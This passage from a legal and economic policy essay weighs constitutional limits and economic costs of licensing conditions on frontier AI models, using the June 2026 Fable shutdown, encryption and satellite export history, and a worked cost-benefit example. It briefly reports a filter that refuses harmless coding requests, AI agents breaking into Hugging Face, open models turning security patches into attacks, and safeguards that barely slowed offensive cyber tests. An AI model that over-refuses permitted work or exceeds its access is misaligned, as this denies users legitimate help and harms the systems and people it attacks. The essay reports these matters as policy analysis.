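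If Commerce demanded such a share for access to an AI company's model abroad, the company could argue that the charge was a tax on exporting. Commerce can require an export licence only if that access is an export, so defending the licence requirement would strengthen the company's argument. The government could still argue that answers from a server are services rather than "Articles". The statutory ban on fees would apply either way.

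A lawsuit would need a willing plaintiff. Nvidia could win in court but still lose its licences, since the government might refuse to grant them without the payment. Dong lists other companies with standing, the legal right to sue, such as cloud providers that lose Chinese customers once those customers can buy the chips. But many of these companies depend on Nvidia for chips or on the government for contracts. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in January 2026, but they asked for its records, not for an end to the arrangement.

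### When a developer is owed a hearing

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process of law. Due process usually requires notice, a chance to respond and an impartial decision-maker. The requirement applies only if the person has a protected interest, and hoping for a benefit does not create one.

David Roth taught at a state university in Wisconsin under a one-year contract, which the university chose not to renew. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing, because nothing in the contract entitled him to another year. Similarly, a developer has a weak claim to a licence that an official may refuse for any reason, and a better one if the law requires the agency to approve any model that passes specified tests.

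A licence already granted is usually more secure than one still being sought. Paul Bell, an uninsured clergyman in Georgia who drove between rural churches, had an accident with a child on a bicycle. The state would suspend his driving licence unless he posted security for the damages, and it refused to consider whether he was at fault. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that the state had to give him a hearing on that question before suspending the licence, because the whole scheme was based on fault.

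Courts decide how much procedure a developer is owed by applying the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistake and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that procedure. Suppose a regulator plans to revoke a licence because an unvetted person used a model's advanced cyber functions. If the regulator identifies the account, the developer may be able to show that the user was a vetted hospital employee whose certificate had expired. A short hearing would cost little and could prevent a very expensive mistake.

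Mark and Scher advise legislators to state when a developer's entitlement begins, because a company may spend heavily on a model before training starts. They also recommend licences that lapse unless the government renews them, so that developers do not acquire a permanent right. This is sensible if the criteria for renewal are clear. But an official who could refuse at will to renew a monthly licence would have nearly the power to revoke it without a hearing.

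### What urgency excuses

In an emergency the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that city inspectors could seize poultry they considered rotten without holding a hearing first, because people might eat it in the meantime, and that the owner could sue later.

When a suspension takes effect before a hearing, the hearing has to follow soon. New York suspended John Barchi, a racehorse trainer, for 15 days after tests found a drug in one of his horses. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court accepted the immediate suspension but rejected the procedure for contesting it, because he could have served all 15 days before the state decided whether he was at fault.

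National security does not remove these duties entirely. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company should have been able to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence.

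The June order on Fable and Mythos took effect immediately. Under *North American Cold Storage*, that was probably excusable if officials believed that attackers could already use the bypass. The lack of an explanation is harder to excuse. When Commerce restricted the H20 in 2025, it at least told Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no such reason. The company spent the next 18 days negotiating with the department that had issued the order, with no neutral person to hear its evidence that GPT-5.5 could do the same things.

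The government would have two good answers. According to Sacks, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before they issued the order, which would have given the company some warning and a chance to respond. The government could also deny that Anthropic had a protected interest, since the Supreme Court said in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That argument is stronger for foreign sales than for contracts with American customers, which the order also disrupted. On balance, Anthropic's best complaint was about the days after June 12, when the government could have given it a prompt hearing without endangering anyone.

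Anthropic might also have complained of unequal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner in return for a water connection, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Court let her sue, although she did not belong to a specially protected group. Mark and Scher think such a claim is very unlikely to defeat an AI regulator, because the regulator needs only a rational reason for the difference in treatment. Commerce could have said that Fable was newer and more capable overall than GPT-5.5.

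Customers are in a weaker position than developers. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents had no right to a hearing when the government withdrew their nursing home's certification, even though many might have to move. Legion, the legal software company that sued over the June order, would have had the same difficulty because the government acted against its supplier.

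### The three conditions under these tests

U, which limits advanced cyber functions to vetted defenders, takes no property. It restricts who can buy something, like the ban on sales that the raisin growers accepted, and it is plainly connected to the danger of cyberattacks. Its main weakness is that it doesn't define "advanced cyber functions", because due process also requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out penalties against broadcasters for brief indecency because the regulator had tightened its policy after the broadcasts. A regulator enforcing U should publish a list of functions and apply any additions only to later conduct.

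A freelancer whom the developer refuses to vet has no due process claim, because the developer is not the government. She might have one if officials kept the list of vetted defenders and the law entitled everyone who met certain criteria to a place on it.

W's connection with the licence depends on what the hospitals receive. Releasing a model with strong cyber skills makes attacks on hospitals more likely, so a duty to help them find and repair flaws addresses a harm that the release creates. A duty to supply cheap software for writing appointment letters does not, just as access to the beach did not improve the view from the road. If *Dolan* applied, the regulator would also have to give some justification for the amount of help it required. It could estimate how many requests a hospital needs to check its own systems and set the minimum at that number.

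P's summary of safety tests is close to the bargain in *Monsanto*, at least for a dangerous model, as long as the law states beforehand what the developer must publish. Congress should leave genuine trade secrets out of the public version, because hospitals can use the results without them and leaving them out avoids a claim for compensation. The regulator could still see the secrets in confidence.

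The penalty for breaching any of the three conditions is loss of permission to release the model, which calls for a hearing before revocation except in an emergency. Hospitals that rely on the model under W would have no constitutional right to take part in that hearing, because of *O'Bannon*. Congress could give them that right in the statute, along with enough notice to move to another model before the licence ends.

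## The economic objections

Even a licence that courts would uphold might do more harm than good. Critics make four economic objections to conditions on AI models: compliance costs favour large firms, conditions that can change discourage investment, users switch to models without conditions, and officials or established companies can use conditions to shut out rivals.

### Compliance costs

Many licence costs are the same for small and large firms. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for an outside safety assessment, one with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it, while one with $20 million would spend 25%. A small firm facing that cost might sell itself to a larger one or never start.

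Europe's general privacy law offers some evidence of this. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that after the law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, though these were short-run effects. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones. A hospital might similarly choose the biggest AI developer because it looks least likely to lose its licence.

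Estimates for AI laws are rougher. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, asked several language models to estimate how much work New York's RAISE Act would create. The act, then a bill, covers safety plans and incident reports. The estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, that is $200,000 to $600,000, or at most 0.12% of the spending of a developer that puts $500 million into training.

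But those were language models' guesses about a draft, and paperwork may be a small part of the cost. In the Federal Register (1998), the Commerce Department estimated the reporting burden of a new encryption export rule at about 815 hours. The estimate covered collecting and filing information, but not the cost of redesigning a product or losing a customer while waiting for approval.

Congress could solve much of the problem by exempting small developers, as Anthropic's draft bill would. But a firm just below the threshold would then have a reason not to grow, and a small firm can still build a dangerous model. Free government testing would help small firms without exempting those that build dangerous models. Neither measure would help a developer that publishes its model's weights if the licence requires it to vet users, because it could not comply however much it spent.

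### Investment when the rules can change

Suppose a developer can train a model for $2 billion and expects to earn $2.1 billion from it over a year. If there is a 10% chance that the government will halt sales halfway through, expected revenue falls by $105 million, to just under $2 billion, and the project no longer covers its costs. A developer that expected $4 billion would still go ahead. Uncertainty therefore eliminates the least profitable projects first, and these are more likely to belong to challengers than to the market leader.

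The June order created uncertainty for developers. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The government had published no measure of that level, so a developer halfway through training could not tell whether its model would be covered.

Customers also invest, by building products around a model. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the order encouraged other countries to develop their own AI by showing that Washington could cut them off without giving reasons. That is plausible, but the trend began before the order. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission published its plan to strengthen local cloud and AI providers on June 3, nine days before the shutdown.

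The amount of investment that uncertainty prevents is hard to measure. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that venture investment in EU technology firms fell relative to investment in American ones after the privacy law took effect. But the law raised both costs and uncertainty, so the study cannot separate their effects. The studies of compulsory licensing do not settle the question either.

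A clear licence could even encourage investment if the alternative is an unexpected order, because a developer can plan around a published test, a fixed term and advance notice of changes. Regulators need some freedom to respond to new dangers, so a sensible rule would apply most changes only to future models and allow faster action in an emergency. Some lost investment may also be desirable, since the conditions are partly meant to discourage dangerous models, such as one that would help criminals attack hospitals.

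### Encryption licences and key recovery

The objection that users will switch has the longest history. In the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only if its keys, the secret numbers that unlock messages, were no longer than 40 bits. Companies wanted to sell software with 56-bit keys, which take about 65,000 times as many guesses to find because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

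On October 1, 1996, Vice President Al Gore offered them a bargain. According to BIS's *Statement of the Vice President* (1996), a company could export 56-bit products if it promised to develop products with "key recovery". In such a product, a trusted party can retrieve a user's key, including for officials with legal authority. The bargain worked as follows:

1. The company submitted a plan for building and selling key-recovery products, and the government reviewed the 56-bit product once.
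2. The company received a six-month export licence.
3. The government renewed the licence every six months if the company met the milestones in its plan.
4. After two years, exports of 56-bit products without key recovery would have to stop.

Products with key recovery could have keys of any length, and Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States. A company had to develop one product to keep permission to sell another, which in AI licensing terms was a working condition.

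Companies' promises to build the software did not create customers for it. Within eight months, 37 companies had submitted plans and the government had approved 32, so the policy looked successful at first. But a foreign bank had little reason to want software that let a third party retrieve its keys, especially if a supplier elsewhere sold software without this feature.

The number of suppliers was disputed. *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, a report by the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department agency that later became BIS, cites a 1997 count of 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries, against 963 American ones. The bureau thought American products were generally better and that exporters exaggerated their losses. It also pointed out that in the 1998 fiscal year it had approved 1,575 applications, worth about $2 billion, and denied 13.

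Those approvals are weak evidence about lost sales, because a customer who has already bought a foreign product does not appear in an American company's application. The bureau admitted that few customers checked the quality of the encryption before buying, and that some foreign producers used the American controls in their marketing. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, marketed itself in much the same way in June 2026, when it told customers that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment" (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

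The bargain also lost value as computers improved. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days. On September 16, Gore dropped the requirement for key-recovery plans. The rule making this change took effect on December 31, just before the two years ran out. In January 2000, while Bernstein's free speech case was still unresolved, the government simplified the remaining controls and promised American companies "new opportunities to sell their products" (Federal Register, 2000).

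Solicitors Journal concludes that the encryption controls harmed American companies without any real security benefit. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the government could not sustain the key-recovery condition. Foreign competition was one of several reasons, and nobody established how many sales American companies lost to it.

### Satellites on the weapons list

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American communications satellite, Intelsat 708, crashed seconds after launch. Engineers from Loral, which had built the satellite, and Hughes, another manufacturer, took part in a review of the accident. Later that year the Clinton administration finished moving commercial communications satellites from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. Many in Congress later feared that the engineers' advice would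 help China build better missiles. In 1998 Congress reversed the move, and commercial satellites and their parts returned to the weapons list on March 15, 1999.

The stricter rules affected more than launches in China. An American manufacturer needed State Department approval to sell a satellite to a customer in an allied country, and often to discuss its technical details with that customer. Foreign satellites with American parts came under the same rules. European manufacturers therefore had a reason to avoid American parts, and the company that became Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites without them. One of these satellites, Chinasat 6B, was launched on a Chinese rocket in 2007.

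Estimates of the damage vary widely:

- Ryan Zelnio, writing in *The Space Review* in 2006, put the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83% on average before 1999 and 50% afterwards.
- In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, companies blamed export controls for about $588 million a year in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006.
- In 2012 the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put the loss of satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009 at $21 billion, or about $2 billion a year.

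The trade group's annual figure is more than three times the survey's. Companies answering a survey can report only the sales they know they lost, and they have an interest in blaming the controls. Anyone estimating losses for a whole industry has to assume what American firms would otherwise have sold. That is hard for satellites, because customers order so few each year that a handful of contracts can change a country's share. A slump in telecommunications also reduced demand after 2000, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. The controls probably caused some of the decline, but it is unclear how much.

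A law signed in January 2013 let the president relax the satellite export controls, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014. Exports to China remained forbidden. In 1998, Congress could have restricted launches in China without treating a sale to Canada as an arms deal. That would have dealt with the risk that prompted the 1998 law and cost much less.

### How soon an open model catches up

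European manufacturers needed years to design satellites without American parts, but a user who loses access to a closed AI model can switch to an open-weight one the same day, if a good enough one exists. The important question about a licence condition is therefore how long users would need to switch to an alternative.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, using an index that combines many tests of general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, covers only cyber skills. It reports that on 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and that on longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched one released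 almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The gap between open and closed models does not always shrink. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. An average can also hide a sudden advance by the closed models. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps it saw from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. The Decoder later reported that British and American government testers had found Kimi K3, a stronger open model than GLM-5.2, well behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks. If a licence condition restricted the strongest cyber functions, users might therefore wait more than six months for a substitute.

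After that, the condition would do little to stop a capable criminal. AISI found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of open models. Open models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. In late October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

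A condition on the closed model therefore mainly gains time. AISI calls the gap a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems. So a condition is more valuable if it comes with early access for hospitals and software makers, and much less valuable if they spend that time waiting for approval.

Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. If American law had barred the company from using such models, it would have lost that help, while a criminal abroad could have kept using them.

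### What the June shutdown cost

The shutdown of Fable gave users a reason to switch, and traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, shows what some of them did. According to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, Anthropic's share of that traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% in the last week of June. Over the same period, the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%.

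The post's figures don't establish its conclusion that customers moved from Anthropic to Z.ai because of the ban. Fable's launch had raised Anthropic's share from 19.1%, so part of the fall reversed that increase. Total traffic on OpenRouter also grew by about a third. Anthropic handled roughly 5.6 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) in the last week of June, up from 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable launched. The starting figure of zero for GLM is also wrong, because the post's own daily counts show an older GLM model in use throughout early June.

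Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 within days of the shutdown, at about a tenth of Fable's price, and would have won some customers anyway. As Gordon notes, Chinese models had taken the top four places on OpenRouter in the week that ended with the shutdown. Price was probably a major reason, since a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable.

The research firm Forrester thought direct losses were limited, because businesses had only had three days to build Fable into their systems. Losing a model that had been available for a year would have cost much more. The disruption continued after Fable returned, since Anthropic capped its use at half the normal weekly limits until July 7, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

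Longer-term costs depend on whether businesses now avoid American models. Fortune (2026) reported that many more American companies were discussing open models, but that the best ones were Chinese. A company that uses a Chinese model risks its reputation, and the US government might later ban the model. Criminals don't have these worries, so switching may be riskier for legitimate businesses than for the people a condition is meant to stop.

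### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a condition requires users to pass vetting before they can use a closed model's advanced cyber functions, and that:

- without the condition, misuse of those functions would cause $400 million of harm a year;
- half of the misusers, who cause half of the harm, cannot switch to another model yet;
- an open model with the same abilities arrives after six months, and everyone can then switch; and
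- vetting costs each of a million legitimate users $80 in time and delay.

The condition prevents $400 million × 50% × 6/12, or $100 million of harm. It costs legitimate users $80 million, so society gains $20 million. Changing one input at a time gives different results:

| Change | Harm prevented | Cost to users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $80 million | Gain of $20 million |
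| Substitute arrives after 4 months | $67 million | $80 million | Loss of $13 million |
| Substitute arrives after 7 months | $117 million | $80 million | Gain of $37 million |
| Only 30% of misusers cannot switch | $60 million | $80 million | Loss of $20 million |
| Vetting costs $120 per user | $100 million | $120 million | Loss of $20 million |
| Yearly harm is $4 billion | $1 billion | $80 million | Gain of $920 million |

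The condition breaks even when the substitute takes 4.8 months to appear. Epoch's four-month estimate for general ability would count against the condition, while its later estimate of six to seven months for cyber skills would support it. A regulator should use the lag for the specific ability it wants to control.

The yearly harm is the input most likely to change the result, because it is the least certain. Estimates of the lag differ by a few months, but an estimate of the harm from future cyberattacks could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If one attack on hospitals could cost billions, a condition might be worthwhile even if it delayed attackers for only a few weeks.

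The calculation leaves out two benefits and one cost. If defenders use the first four months to fix flaws that would otherwise cause another $40 million of harm, the total benefit is $107 million, and the condition is worthwhile despite the early substitute. Users also don't have to repeat all of their vetting for each new model. If renewal costs $20 per user and the next model would add another $400 million of yearly harm, even a four-month delay would easily justify the cost. The omitted cost is the loss of legitimate customers who leave for good.

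### Shutting out rivals

A licence can protect established companies from competition, as it did in the American airline industry. From 1938 until deregulation in 1978, a new airline needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which considered whether the public needed its service. Existing airlines could argue that the public did not. Between 1950 and 1974, 79 companies applied to enter the scheduled domestic market, and the board admitted none. Deregulation removed the test of public need but kept separate safety certificates, and many new airlines began flying.

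An AI licence should likewise depend on whether a model is safe, not on whether the market needs another one. But even a safety test can exclude rivals if officials apply it selectively. The R Street Institute makes this complaint about the June order, which singled out Anthropic during its legal fight with the administration over military use. One person familiar with the order told Axios that its ultimate effect was that companies "will not screw with the White House".

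Competitors might also supply the evidence. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* relays a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted officials to the flaw in Fable. Amazon sells its own models but also invests in Anthropic, so it had reasons both to harm and to protect the company. No public evidence shows that it wanted a shutdown. Still, a less scrupulous company could exploit a system that lets its report take a rival's model offline within days.

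Established developers may also ask for conditions that suit them. OpenAI favoured licensing in 2023, and Anthropic has written its own bill. But the June order is hard to explain simply as large companies using regulation to protect themselves. Amodei had recently called for a government power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism. The order had no such safeguards, and it harmed his company.

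A company can sincerely support a rule that hurts its competitors, so the rule's terms matter more than the company's motive. Anthropic's draft exempts small developers, which reduces the concern about competition. A proposal from Anthropic to require vetting of users would be more suspicious, because Anthropic sells access to Claude through its own servers and competes with companies that publish weights. Private licences can exclude rivals too, most directly by forbidding customers to build competing models.

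Congress could limit these abuses by requiring a regulator to publish its criteria and test models with similar abilities in the same way. If a competitor's complaint prompted an investigation, the regulator should disclose that and check the evidence independently. Competitors should be able to submit test results but have no say in whether a model gets a licence.

### The economic case for conditions

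The price of a model usually leaves out the harm it may do to others. Someone who pays Anthropic $50 for a million tokens and uses the output to attack a hospital's network pays the hospital nothing. The hospital could in theory sue, but it may never find the attacker or learn which model they used. Developers therefore have too little financial reason to prevent such attacks, and a licence condition can give them more.

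Conditions can also protect careful developers from losing customers to less careful ones. The filter Anthropic trained in June blocks more harmless coding requests, so some customers may choose a competitor with weaker safeguards. If every developer had to meet the same standard, Anthropic would lose fewer customers by being careful. This works only for the developers the law covers. The White House's voluntary framework does not cover open models, according to The Next Web, and a strict rule for closed models alone would give users another reason to switch to open ones.

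A condition may also allow a wider release than officials would otherwise accept. The Commerce Department, for example, lifted its June controls only after Anthropic made commitments. In the worked example, suppose a six-month government ban on the advanced cyber functions would cost each legitimate user $300. The total would be $300 million, compared with $80 million for vetting. If the vetting worked, the ban would prevent little more harm, because half of the misusers could switch to another model either way.

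That comparison is fair only if the government would have imposed a ban. If it would otherwise have allowed an unrestricted release, the condition has to prevent enough harm to justify the full $80 million. Officials who can threaten a ban will find it easy to call their conditions generous, so they should have to publish the evidence that a ban was justified.
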